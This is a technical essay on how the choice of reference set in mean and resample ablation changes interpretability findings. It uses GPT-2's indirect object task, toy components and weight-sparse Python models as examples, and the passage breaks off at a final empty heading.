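# The reference class problem for typical activations in mean and resample ablation

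## Ablation, typical activations and the reference class problem

Researchers use ablation to test whether a part of a neural network matters to something the network does. They run the network on an input, replace the part's output with another value, let the rest of the computation continue, and compare the result with that of the unmodified network. They have to replace the output rather than just remove it, because later parts of the network need numbers from earlier ones. A common choice is a typical value, either the part's average output or its output on another input picked at random.

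An output is typical only relative to some set of inputs. The average output of a part of a language model over web pages differs from its average over sentences about two people in a shop. The same part can seem essential when its output is replaced with one from the first set, but seem to do nothing when the replacement comes from the second. This difficulty has the same form as the reference class problem in the philosophy of probability.

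### Tokens, heads and activations

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a position. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each position has its own list of numbers, called the residual stream. The list starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and each layer adds to it in turn. A layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and one MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the residual stream as a shared channel that each head and MLP reads from and adds its output to. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher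 the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

Here, a component is the part of the model being tested, whether a head, an MLP, or a single neuron inside an MLP. Its activation is the set of numbers it outputs at a given token position in a given input. These numbers can differ across positions and texts, so defining a typical activation requires choosing which positions and texts to include.

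Much of the research uses GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP, so 144 heads in all. It is tiny by present standards, and researchers understand its internals better than those of almost any other language model.

### The indirect object task

GPT-2 small continues the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", as an English speaker would. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) named this task indirect object identification, since Mary is the indirect object of "gave". Its prompts came from 15 sentence templates, filled with first names from a list of 100 and with places and objects from a short list of common words, all of them one token long. A simple rule solves every prompt: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

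Their main measure is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated name. Logits work on a logarithmic scale, so a difference of *d* makes the right name *e*^*d* times as probable as the repeated one. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, a factor of about 35, and it ranked the right name above the repeated one 99.3 percent of the time. The mean probability of the right name was only 49 percent, because the model also gives some probability to tokens that are neither name. The logit difference ignores those other tokens, so it shows which of the two names the model favours but not whether the model was likely to produce a name at all.

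The task has stayed in use longer than the model. Li and Subramani tested five newer models, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, on this task and five others.

### One ablation from start to finish

Wang and colleagues identified a group of heads they called name mover heads, which includes head 9 of layer 9 (counting both from zero). At the last token of the prompt, "to", these heads put most of their attention on the right name (0.59 on average, out of a total of 1 for all positions), and their output to the residual stream raises that name's logit.

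To ablate this head, the researcher first does a clean run, in which she feeds in the sentence without changing any activations, and records that the logit for "Mary" is, say, 3.5 higher than the logit for "John". She then picks a replacement activation for the head at the last position and runs the same sentence again. Layers 0 to 8 compute exactly what they computed before. At layer 9, her code adds the replacement to the residual stream instead of the head's own output. The MLP of layer 9 and all the heads and MLPs of layers 10 and 11 then receive an altered stream, and the output of each may change as a result. If "Mary" now leads by 2.9, the effect of the ablation on this prompt is 0.6 (the figures are invented). She repeats the procedure on many prompts and averages the effects.

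Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, have a compact notation for this. *M*(*x*) is the output of the model on input *x*, and *M*_A(*x*, *v*) is its output on the same input when component A has the value *v* and every later component recomputes its output accordingly. With LD for the logit difference, the effect of ablating A is

effect = average over task prompts *x* of [ LD(*M*(*x*)) − LD(*M*_A(*x*, *v*)) ].

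Task prompts are the inputs on which the researcher measures the behaviour, here the sentences with two names. A positive effect means the component was helping, but negative effects also occur. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied models of three to four billion parameters that learn made-up labels for sentences from a few examples in the prompt. They found about two dozen heads that suppress whichever label came last. Ablating those heads nearly tripled the model's preference for the right label and left the model biased toward the most recent one.

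### What goes in place of the activation

Only *v* in the formula is still unspecified. Let *r* be an input paired with a token position in it, *a*(*r*) the component's activation there, and *R* the reference set of such pairs from which the replacement comes. The main types of ablation differ as follows.

| Type | Replacement value *v* | Reference set |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | None |
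| Mean ablation | (1/\|*R*\|) × Σ *a*(*r*), summed over all *r* in *R* | *R* |
| Resample ablation | *a*(*r*) for one *r* drawn at random from *R* | *R* |
| Counterfactual ablation | *a*(*x*′), where *x*′ is an altered version of the prompt *x* itself | The altered version or versions of *x* |
| Noise ablation | the component's own activation plus random noise | None |
| Optimal ablation | the constant that does the least damage on the task prompts | None for the value, though the search for it uses the task prompts |

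Zero ablation is the oldest and simplest method. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, rate mean ablation as slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for an activation. In mean ablation, the researcher averages the activations first and then runs the model once per prompt. In resample ablation, she runs the model with one actual activation after another and averages the results. Because a transformer is not a linear function, the two can give different answers even with the same reference class *R*. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* uses resampling to test explanations of how a network does something. Such an explanation implies that certain activations could be swapped for those from other inputs without harm, so the researcher swaps them and checks the result.

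Researchers use these names less consistently than the table suggests. Heimersheim and Nanda treat resample ablation as one form of activation patching, which means copying activations from one run into another, and they list "interchange intervention" and "causal tracing" as other names for it. In their usage, the copied activations normally come from a task prompt altered so that the information needed for the right answer is missing or different. For the indirect object task, an altered prompt might read "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", where no name occurs twice and so no name is the right answer.

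A researcher can ablate a whole component, so that everything downstream receives the replacement, or a single connection, so that only one later component receives it and the others still get the original. GPT-2 small has 32,491 such connections by Li and Janson's count. They also distinguish total ablation, in which the replacement is statistically independent of the prompt under test, from partial ablation, in which it is not. Zero, mean and resample ablation are total when *R* is fixed. If *R* varies with the prompt, for instance because it contains altered prompts built on the same sentence template, the replacement carries some information about the prompt and the ablation is only partial.

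### Removing one component, or everything else

Ablating one head leaves the other 155 components of GPT-2 small in place. If the damage exceeds some stated amount, the component is necessary for the behaviour, given that the rest of the model is intact. The opposite experiment keeps a circuit, a subset of components or connections that supposedly carries out the behaviour, and ablates everything else. If the behaviour survives, the circuit is sufficient for it. *Retrieval and competition* (2026) reports a version of this experiment on a model of protein sequences, with zeros everywhere except in the proposed circuit, and describes it as the inverse of removing one component.

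How closely the circuit on its own reproduces the full model is its faithfulness. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, express it for the indirect object task as the percentage of the logit difference recovered:

faithfulness = 100 × (logit difference with everything outside the circuit ablated) / (logit difference of the full model).

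A circuit can score above 100 percent if the ablated parts were suppressing the right answer, and below 0 if the circuit alone gives the wrong name a higher logit. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads. When they mean-ablated all other heads, the logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, a score of 87 percent.

The first experiment takes one component's output from the reference set *R*, while the second may take nearly all of them from it. The indirect object circuit includes its 26 heads only at certain token positions, and these head-position pairs make up 1.1 percent of the total. So in the run that gave 87 percent, almost 99 percent of the attention head outputs were averages over *R*, while the MLPs ran as usual. A faithfulness score therefore measures how the circuit performs when combined with those averages, which would change with a different *R*.

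A component can also be necessary without being sufficient, or the reverse, for reasons unrelated to *R*. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with two imaginary circuits. In one, the output appears only if components A and B both work, so ablating either destroys the behaviour, though neither is enough by itself. In the other, either A or B is enough. Ablating only one then causes no damage because the other still works, and a researcher who tests one component at a time concludes that both do nothing. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) make the same point about real circuits. They write that a circuit that performs a unique step of a larger job is necessary but not sufficient, while one that duplicates work done elsewhere is sufficient but not necessary.

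GPT-2 small contains something close to the second case. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. Other heads that had contributed little before took over copying the name. Someone who looked only at the 5 percent drop would conclude that the heads that most directly produce the answer are barely necessary.

The sizes can differ as well. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) traces how four models, including GPT-2, handle the distinction between living and lifeless things. The circuits sufficient for the task were often large, but replacing just the 20 top-ranked connections with their values from altered prompts brought faithfulness below 0.1 in every model, where the full model scores 1.

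Removing any sizeable piece of a network tends to hurt its performance, so Li and Subramani compare ablating the circuit with ablating a random set of other components of the same number and kind. Their necessity score is the accuracy after ablating the random set minus the accuracy after ablating the circuit, divided by the accuracy of the intact model. By this measure, most of the circuits they built from whole heads and MLPs were necessary, but they were hardly specific to their tasks. With one of the two methods they used for finding circuits, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks. Li and Subramani used zero ablation for these results and reached the same conclusions when they repeated the experiments with mean ablation, so changing the replacement value does not always change the conclusion.

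### The class that the phrase leaves out

Suppose we want to estimate the chance that a 60-year-old woman who smokes will reach 80. We could use the share of all 60-year-olds who reach 80, the share of all smokers who do, or the share of 60-year-old smokers who do. Suppose these are 65, 40 and 50 percent (again, invented figures). Each is a correct frequency for a group she belongs to, and the question gives no reason to prefer one group over the others. She is also a woman, lives in a city and has two parents who lived past 90, and each of these facts places her in more groups with their own frequencies.

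This is the reference class problem, which arises when a case falls under several descriptions and the probability assigned to it changes with the description. The reference class is the group whose frequency is used as the probability. Adding detail does not solve the problem, because the most detailed description fits only the woman herself, and in a class of one the frequency of reaching 80 is either 0 or 1. Philosophers have proposed rules for choosing the class, and some have replied that a probability is always relative to a class, so the question about the woman was incomplete without one.

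"This head's typical output" is incomplete in the same way. The word "to" at the end of the sentence about Mary and John is a token in English text, the last token of a prompt, the last token of a prompt in which one of two names occurs twice, and the last token of a prompt built on one particular template. A name mover head has an average output over each of these classes. Suppose for simplicity that its output is a single number measuring how strongly it promotes some name, averaging 0.1 over ordinary text, where few positions call for a name, and 3 over the task prompts. Both averages would be the head's typical output, but replacing its output with 0.1 nearly switches the head off, while replacing it with 3 leaves it at about its usual strength on the task.

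A reference class with only one member is also a problem for ablation. If *R* contains only the prompt and position being tested, the mean equals the original activation. Ablation then changes nothing, so every component appears dispensable.

General definitions of mean ablation usually don't specify the reference class. Heimersheim and Nanda refer to the "dataset mean", Miller and colleagues to the mean over "some distribution", and Wang and colleagues to an average over "some reference distribution". Individual studies use different classes but call the method mean ablation in each case. Li and Janson cite 2020 work by Ghorbani and Zou that took the mean over the training data. Their own formula takes the mean over the task prompts and uses the same symbol for the prompts under test and the reference set, which obscures the choice of class. Gao and Gao average over whichever set of prompts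 they are studying. Wang and colleagues average over altered prompts with the same template, because averages over the task prompts themselves would still contain information that helps with the task.

The parallel with probability is limited because the reference class helps estimate something still unknown, whether the woman will reach 80, while the researcher already knows the head's activation from the clean run. Her reference set determines what counts as removing the head, and therefore what the experiment measures. An insurer who groups customers badly eventually finds out, because the claims don't match the forecasts. But two researchers who ablate the same head with different reference sets can both report accurate numbers, one finding the head necessary and the other finding it dispensable, and no failed prediction will later reveal a bad choice of reference set.

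## What a replacement value keeps and what it removes

Two researchers who ablate the same head with different reference sets remove different parts of its activation. To see which parts, write the activation on an input *x* as

*a*(*x*) = μ_R + δ_R(*x*),

where μ_R is the component's mean activation over the reference set *R*, and δ_R(*x*) is the amount by which the activation on *x* departs from that mean. Mean ablation keeps μ_R and deletes δ_R(*x*), while zero ablation deletes both.

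Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, use this split to explain why the two methods measure different kinds of importance. They studied attention heads that become active when a model learns to reason at length. In a pilot on competition mathematics, they mean-ablated five of these heads and, separately, five heads associated with the model before that training. Ablating either group lowered the score from about 60 to about 50, so the test hardly distinguished them. They attributed this to how hard it is to build a suitable reference set for problems that vary so much in length and content, and used zero ablation for their main results.

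How an activation divides into μ_R and δ_R(*x*) depends on the reference class R. Wang and colleagues give the example of a head that outputs names. Over prompts that all call for a name, the head always promotes some name, but which one varies. The mean over those prompts therefore contains "promote a name", and the identity of the name falls into δ_R(*x*). Over web text the head rarely promotes any name, so most of "promote a name" falls into δ_R(*x*) as well, even though the head's activation on the sentence about Mary and John is the same in both cases.

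Wang and colleagues, and later Miller and colleagues, summarise this by saying that mean ablation removes the information that varies across *R* and preserves the information that is constant. However, varying information disappears from the mean completely only when its values cancel out. If a tenth of the inputs in *R* have some property, for example, the mean still contains a tenth of that property's usual signal.

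A reference set can accidentally have only one member, in which case ablation leaves the activation unchanged. Li and Janson encountered this with the indirect object prompts, which differ in length. Only the longest prompt has a token at the last position, so the mean there identifies the prompt. For their constant replacements, they therefore used a single value for all positions from the length of the shortest prompt onward. Ablation also changes nothing at the first token position, but this is harmless because the activation there is the same for every prompt and so contains no information about the prompt.

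### The distance between two means

Suppose *R* consists of subgroups. Web text, for instance, contains news reports, recipes, computer code and a few sentences that resemble the task prompts. Take one subgroup *k*, with mean activation μ_k. For an input *x* from this subgroup, adding and subtracting μ_k gives

*a*(*x*) − μ_R = (*a*(*x*) − μ_k) + (μ_k − μ_R).

The left side is what mean ablation removes. A convenient measure of its size is the squared length, the sum of the squares of the entries. Squaring the right side gives

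|*a*(*x*) − μ_k|² + 2(*a*(*x*) − μ_k)·(μ_k − μ_R) + |μ_k − μ_R|².

Now average over the inputs in subgroup *k*. In the middle term, μ_k − μ_R is the same for every input, and *a*(*x*) − μ_k averages to zero because μ_k is the average of *a*(*x*). The middle term vanishes, which leaves

mean squared change on *k* = (average of |*a*(*x*) − μ_k|² over *k*) + |μ_k − μ_R|².

The average on the right is the spread within the subgroup. If the researcher uses the subgroup as her reference set, μ_R equals μ_k and she removes only this spread. With a broader set, she also removes the difference between μ_k and μ_R.

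*On the cost of essentially fair clusterings* (2018), a paper about sorting data points into groups, treats this identity as folklore and states it for any point in place of μ_R. The reference set therefore does not have to contain the subgroup. The formula also covers averages over altered prompts and, with zero in place of μ_R, zero ablation. It also implies that μ_k is the constant replacement with the smallest mean squared change to the subgroup's activations.

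The difference between the means can be much larger than the spread. The invented head from earlier has an output that averages 0.1 over ordinary text and 3 over the task prompts. If its output on the task prompts has a standard deviation of 0.5, replacing that output with the task mean gives a mean squared change of 0.5² = 0.25. Replacing it with the ordinary-text mean gives 0.25 + 2.9² = 8.66, and 97 percent of that comes from the distance between the means.

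How far apart the means are depends partly on how common the subgroup is in *R*. If it makes up a fraction *p* of *R*, and the rest of *R* has mean μ_rest, then μ_R = *p*μ_k + (1 − *p*)μ_rest, and so

μ_k − μ_R = (1 − *p*)(μ_k − μ_rest).

If sentences like the task prompts make up 0.1 percent of *R*, mean ablation removes 99.9 percent of the average difference between their activations and those of the other sentences in *R*, but it removes only half of that difference if they make up half of *R*.

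The vector μ_k − μ_R can also be added to a model's activations to steer its behaviour. Researchers often get steering vectors by subtracting one mean from another. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a shortcut for when no matched contrasting examples exist, which is to take the mean over the examples that show the behaviour and subtract the mean over the full dataset. This is μ_k − μ_R, with those examples as the subgroup and the full dataset as *R*. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) found that steering worked better when researchers subtracted the offset that activations have in common. So the part that a broad set removes and a narrow one keeps can be the signal that distinguishes the behaviour from other text.

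Still, a large change to the activation may do little damage to the output. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this on image classifiers. They wrote mean ablation as adding μ_R − *a*(*x*) to the residual stream, then ran the model again with the entries of that vector shuffled, which changed its direction but kept its length. In the smallest MambaVision model, the real and shuffled changes both did little damage on average, and nearly the same amount. But in DeiT-Small, another classifier, mean-ablating the first attention layer lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, while a shuffled change of the same size lowered it by 10.1. In the next layer, the real ablation lowered accuracy by 9.7 points and the shuffled change by 5.4. The subgroup formula therefore measures how far a reference set moves the activation, but the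 effect on the behaviour also depends on the direction.

### A component that writes two numbers

A made-up component shows how these differences affect the output. The example simplifies the choice Wang and colleagues faced between averaging over task prompts and averaging over altered ones.

At the last token of a prompt, the component writes two numbers, *u* and *v*. (The letter *v* stood for the replacement value earlier. Here the replacement is always a mean, μ_R.) The number *u* is 1 if a name occurs twice in the prompt and 0 otherwise. The number *v* shows which of two names is repeated, with +1 for John and −1 for Mary, and it is 0 if neither is. The margin for the right answer, which plays the part of the logit difference, is

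margin = 2*u* + *s*·*v*,

where *s* is the value of *v* that belongs to the prompt under test. Ablation changes *u* and *v* but not *s*, which is a fact about the prompt. In the clean run *u* = 1 and *v* = *s*, so the margin is 2 + *s*² = 3 whichever name is repeated.

The researcher now mean-ablates the component with four different reference sets.

| Reference set | Mean of (*u*, *v*) | Margin after ablation | Drop |
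|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that repeat the same name as the prompt under test | (1, *s*) | 2 + *s*² = 3 | 0 |
| All task prompts, half repeating each name | (1, 0) | 2 + 0 = 2 | 1 |
| Web text, 10 percent of it with a repeated name | (0.1, 0) | 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Prompts with three different names | (0, 0) | 0 | 3 |

Prompts that repeat the same name all produce the same activation, so replacing it with their mean changes nothing. The mean over all task prompts keeps *u*, which is always 1, and removes *v*, because its +1s and −1s cancel. In the web text, a tenth of the passages have *u* = 1, so the mean of *u* is 0.1, and *v* again averages to zero if the two names are equally common. In prompts with three different names, *u* and *v* are always 0, so their means are also 0.

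If a component counts as necessary when the drop exceeds 2, this one is dispensable with task prompts as the reference class and necessary with web text. Any cutoff from 1 up to 2.8 gives the same split. Replacing the component's activation with the task-prompt average tests whether the margin depends on its information about *which* name is repeated, and the margin drops by 1. Using the three-name average tests the margin's dependence on both kinds of information together.

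The web-text result also depends on which passages are used. If a fraction *p* of them contain a repeated name, the mean is (*p*, 0) and the drop is 3 − 2*p*. With a cutoff of 2, the component is necessary when *p* is below one half and dispensable otherwise. A researcher could reverse the conclusion by switching from web pages to short stories with a few recurring characters, without changing the model or the test prompts.

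The squared length of the change in the activation is 0, 1, 1.81 and 2 for the four ablations. Switching from task prompts to web text less than doubles this squared change but nearly triples the drop in the margin, because the margin counts *u* twice. If the margin were *u* + 2*s*·*v* instead, the clean margin would still be 3 and the squared changes would be the same. But averaging over the task prompts would lower the margin by 2 instead of 1.

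### Balanced and unbalanced sets

The +1s and −1s cancelled because half the task prompts repeated each name. Suppose instead that a fraction *q* of those prompts repeat the same name as the prompt under test. The mean of *v* is then *q*·*s* − (1 − *q*)·*s* = (2*q* − 1)*s*, and the margin drops by 2(1 − *q*). If 80 percent of the reference prompts repeat John, a prompt that repeats John loses 0.4 and one that repeats Mary loses 1.6. The average loss over equal numbers of John and Mary prompts is still 1, so it would not show the imbalance.

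Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, derive the same expression, 2*q* − 1, for real neurons. They had four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for more than half of the effect they measured. Each statement had a partner with the same wording but the opposite truth value. They placed every replacement on a scale where +1 is the neuron's own activation on the statement, −1 is its activation on the partner, and 0 is the midpoint. The mean-ablation replacement averages 2*q* − 1 on this scale, which is 0 for a balanced set.

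For individual statements, however, it can be far from 0, because the scale divides by the difference between a statement and its partner, which is tiny for some pairs. The most extreme value in their data had a magnitude of 5.1. This cannot happen in the toy example, where every pair of prompts differs by the same amount.

Some researchers deliberately balance their reference sets. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports an experiment with a reference set of 200 trials, 50 for each combination of whether the model's answer was an error and whether the model flagged it as one, so that the mean would not favour any outcome. The paper warns against treating this mean as a neutral state, just as averaging the word vectors for "brilliant" and "terrible" does not produce the vector for "mediocre". The toy component illustrates the problem, because its mean over the task prompts,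 (1, 0), would indicate that a name is repeated but is neither John nor Mary, and no task prompt produces that activation. Experiments are needed to find out how the rest of a real network responds to such an input.

In the table, the narrowest set caused no damage because the researcher matched it to each prompt, using John prompts for John and Mary prompts for Mary. If she used the mean over the John prompts for every prompt, those that repeat John would lose nothing and those that repeat Mary would lose 2. The average loss would be 1, the same as with the mean over all task prompts. Ahmad and colleagues prove a more general version, assuming that later components respond linearly. Any replacement that is the same for every class of prompt removes the differences between classes and can change only the level they share. The reference set therefore has to change with the prompt to preserve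 the information about which name is repeated.

### Sets with the same mean

In mean ablation, *R* affects the model's output only through μ_R, so two reference sets with the same mean give the same output on every prompt. The web text in the table had mean (0.1, 0). A set of template sentences, 10 percent of them balanced task prompts and 90 percent with three different names, has the same mean and produces the same drop of 2.8, though it contains no web text. Resample ablation lacks this property unless the output depends linearly on the activation, and a readout with a threshold is not linear.

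The name of a reference set is therefore a poor guide to its effect, but a researcher can compare two sets before running any ablation by computing both means. If the means are equal, the second experiment would only repeat the first. The means may differ even when the labels on the data don't show it. Kousar and Zia computed their means from photographs at 224 by 224 pixels and recomputed them when they ran MambaVision at 384 pixels. If they had reused the old means, they would have missed a difference of 0.23 percentage points between the damage from real and shuffled changes.

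*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared mean and zero ablation on the 1 percent of units most involved in judging whether sentences were grammatical. The study replaced these units' activations once with zeros and once with a mean over grammatical sentences, then correlated the two sets of performance drops. In five models, including Llama and Mistral, the means were almost exactly zero, and the correlations were between 0.988 and 0.999. In GPT-2, the means were often well away from zero, and the correlation was 0.541. When the mean is close to zero, the two methods insert nearly the same value, so they should agree regardless of which sentences went into the mean.

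### When the change is small

If two means differ only a little, calculus gives the difference between their effects. Let *g*(*x*) be the gradient of the output measure, such as the logit difference, with respect to the component's activation in the clean run. It lists how much the output would change per unit of change in each entry of the activation. For a small change, the effect of mean ablation on prompt *x* is approximately

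effect with *R* ≈ *g*(*x*)·(*a*(*x*) − μ_R).

*AtP* (2024) gives this estimate, with the opposite sign, for replacements taken from another prompt. Its attraction is cost, since two ordinary runs of the model and one gradient computation produce estimates for all components at once. Now subtract the estimate for a reference set *R*₂ from the estimate for *R*₁. The activation *a*(*x*) drops out, leaving

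effect with *R*₁ − effect with *R*₂ ≈ *g*(*x*)·(μ_R₂ − μ_R₁).

Two sets can thus have distant means and still give similar results if the output is insensitive to the direction in which the means differ. In the toy example the margin is linear, so the formula is exact. The gradient is (2, *s*), and the mean over task prompts minus the mean over web text is (0.9, 0). Their dot product is 1.8, which equals the difference between the drops of 2.8 and 1.

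Averaging over the task prompts adds something, because both the gradient and the activation can change from prompt to prompt. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, worked this out for zero ablation of features, which are directions in a model's activations that a separate network has learned to pick out. The same steps for mean ablation with a fixed set *R* give

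average effect ≈ ḡ·(ā − μ_R) + *C*,

where ḡ and ā are the averages of the gradient and the activation over the task prompts, and *C* is the covariance between them, summed over the entries. Only ḡ·(ā − μ_R) depends on *R*. In the toy example ḡ = (2, 0) and ā = (1, 0), and *C* = 1 because *v* and its gradient both equal *s*. Web text then gives 2 × 0.9 + 1 = 2.8.

When *R* is the set of task prompts, μ_R equals ā and only *C* remains. To this approximation, a component has no measured effect if it contributes the same helpful signal on every task prompt and the network is equally sensitive to that signal each time. With any other fixed *R*, the measured effect also includes the constant signal, in proportion to how far μ_R is from ā.

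*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared gradient estimates of ablation effects with measured effects for individual connections, on a task of completing documentation for computer code. The estimates explained only 27 percent of the variance in the measured effects and were about twice as large as they should have been. Guo and colleagues had more success with single features in four models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3.1. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91 to 97 percent of cases. When they pushed features to five times the largest activation they had observed, the estimate was off by more than half its size for most features.

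The main error comes from curvature, the change in the gradient between *a*(*x*) and μ_R, and it grows roughly with the square of the distance between them. The gradient formula is therefore least reliable for broad reference sets, whose means tend to lie far from the activations on the task prompts. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a correction. If the output is smooth enough, the remaining error should grow no faster than the cube of the distance, and the estimated bound held for 82 percent of the component and prompt pairs tested in GPT-2 and 95 percent in Gemma 2 2B.

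Ahmad and colleagues found that, in their models, the contributions of later components changed almost linearly as a neuron's activation moved from its value on a statement to its value on the opposite statement. Lines fitted to three replacement values predicted the responses in between with a typical error of 9 percent of the response range. The response levelled off beyond the opposite statement's activation. A mean over web text may well lie outside the range that the task prompts cover. In the toy example it does, since *u* is 1 on every task prompt and 0.1 in the web-text mean.

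## Averaging over pretraining text

The broadest reference set in common use is the model's pretraining text. Any single task makes up a tiny share of that text, so mean ablation over this set removes almost all of the difference between a component's average on the task prompts and its average on everything else.

Much of that difference is unrelated to choosing between the answers. For a name mover head, the difference includes the general signal to promote a name, which all the indirect object prompts share. If everything outside a circuit is set to its pretraining mean, the circuit therefore has to include the parts of the model that determine when a name should come next.

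One early use of a broad average was on networks for which the choice of average hardly mattered. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) ranked the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier, by how much each contributed to its accuracy. A filter is roughly the counterpart of a neuron in networks that process images. They removed a filter by fixing its output at its mean over a set of validation images. Accuracy fell from 74 to 38 percent when they removed the top 10 filters and to 8 percent when they removed the top 20, while removing 20 random filters made no difference.

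Li and Janson describe that reference set as the training distribution. The validation images were kept out of training but came from the same collection, ImageNet, so the two means should be close. The validation images were also the same kind of image as those in the accuracy test, because the classifier is trained for only one task. A language model learns from many kinds of text, but researchers then test it on one narrow task, so the mean over its training text differs from the mean over the task's text.

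*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) also used broad text as test inputs. It studied head 7 of layer 10 in GPT-2 small, which lowers the logit of the correct answer on the indirect object task. On OpenWebText, an open replica of GPT-2's pretraining data, the head lowers the logits of words from the context that earlier layers favour. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers favour "love" and the head suppresses it. On average this improves the model's predictions. Ablating everything in the head except this mechanism preserved 76.9 percent of the head's effect on the output, where 100 percent is the effect of ordinary mean ablation. The percentage therefore also depends on the reference set used to compute the mean, because a different set would change the effect that counts as 100 percent.

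### Pruning sparse models of Python code

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, used the pretraining mean to find circuits in models they had designed to be easy to interpret. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

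They then wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations. In one, it must close a string with a single or double quotation mark to match the opening one. In another, it must close a list with one bracket or two, depending on how deeply the list is nested.

For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 86 percent on the right continuation across prompts. Their nodes were much finer than heads and MLPs. Each was a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single number that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. They used an optimisation procedure to choose which nodes to keep, balancing the task loss against the number of nodes, and kept the same nodes for every prompt and token position. They fixed each deleted node at its mean over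 the pretraining distribution. Finally, they fitted a scale and a shift to the logits because pruned models were often poorly calibrated, though they were unsure whether this step is justified in general.

At any given task loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models with the same pretraining loss. The circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another identifies its type, and an attention head carries the type to the end of the string.

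Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test, ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the network intact. Performance on the tasks collapsed, which would not have happened if the rest of the network contained a full duplicate of the circuit.

Even ablating to the pretraining mean preserves whatever a node outputs nearly everywhere. The attention head in the string-closing circuit uses a query channel (which helps determine where the head attends) that barely varies. When Gao and colleagues fixed this channel at a constant value across the whole pretraining distribution, the loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set it to zero. Mean ablation also inserts a constant, so it can make such a channel look nearly dispensable even though the head uses it.

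### The variable name that paired prompts hide

Gao and colleagues argue that replacing activations with their means over pretraining text gives more complete circuits than activation patching, which takes the replacement from a paired prompt with the opposite answer. In their example task, `set_or_string`, the code creates a variable either as a set, with `current = set()`, or as a string, with `current = ""`. When the variable's name comes up again later, the model has to continue with `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string. The two prompts in a pair differ only in the line that creates the variable. Both use the same variable name, which changes from pair to pair.

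To solve the task, the model has to find the line where this variable was created. In a version of the task with one fixed variable name, Gao and colleagues traced this to two attention heads. A head in layer 4 copies the variable's name onto the `set()` or `""` token. When the name appears again, a head in layer 6 uses it to find that token and copies the type to the final position.

Suppose a researcher ablates a node that carries the name by replacing its activation with the one from the paired prompt. The paired prompt contains the same name, so the new activation matches the old one and the output doesn't change. The pruning procedure can therefore delete the node, and the finished circuit lacks the part that handles the name. If the researcher instead uses the node's mean activation over pretraining text, the name is lost, the lookup fails, and the procedure has to keep the node.

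Whether the name survives depends on both the source of the replacement and the way the prompts vary:

| Source of the replacement | New name for each pair | Same name in every prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The other prompt in the pair | Kept | Kept |
| Average over the task prompts | Mostly removed | Kept |
| Average over pretraining text | Mostly removed | Mostly removed |

When names differ between pairs, averaging over the task prompts would expose the missing part about as well as averaging over pretraining text. The `set_or_string` case is therefore more an argument against pairing than for pretraining text. The fixed-name version supports pretraining text more directly, because the name is constant across the task and only averaging over a broader set removes it. Gao and colleagues used pretraining means for that version, and the circuit they found included the name-copying step.

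They add that in early experiments patching made it much easier to get good scores but produced circuits they found unsatisfying. A researcher who only wants to know where the model stores the difference between a set and a string may still prefer the paired prompt, which holds everything else fixed. If she wants to find everything the model needs to answer, she will miss some of it by using the paired prompt.

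In a replication, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained weight-sparse models on simple English stories and pruned them on three tasks. In nearly every comparison, zero ablation gave smaller circuits than ablation to the pretraining mean at the same loss, so he used zero ablation from then on. The sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits than a dense one, clearly on two tasks but only partly on the third. This suggests that the advantage of sparse models does not depend entirely on the pretraining mean.

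But Drori could also prune a model into doing a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95 percent accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing the right pronoun. Pruning had produced a behaviour with no sensible counterpart in the original model. He later thought that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though the pronoun task would have needed around 100 nodes. He used zero ablation for the nonsense task, so it is still unclear how easily pruning could produce such behaviours with pretraining means. Either way, a smaller circuit is weak evidence that the researcher chose the right replacement.

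### What "pretraining text" leaves open

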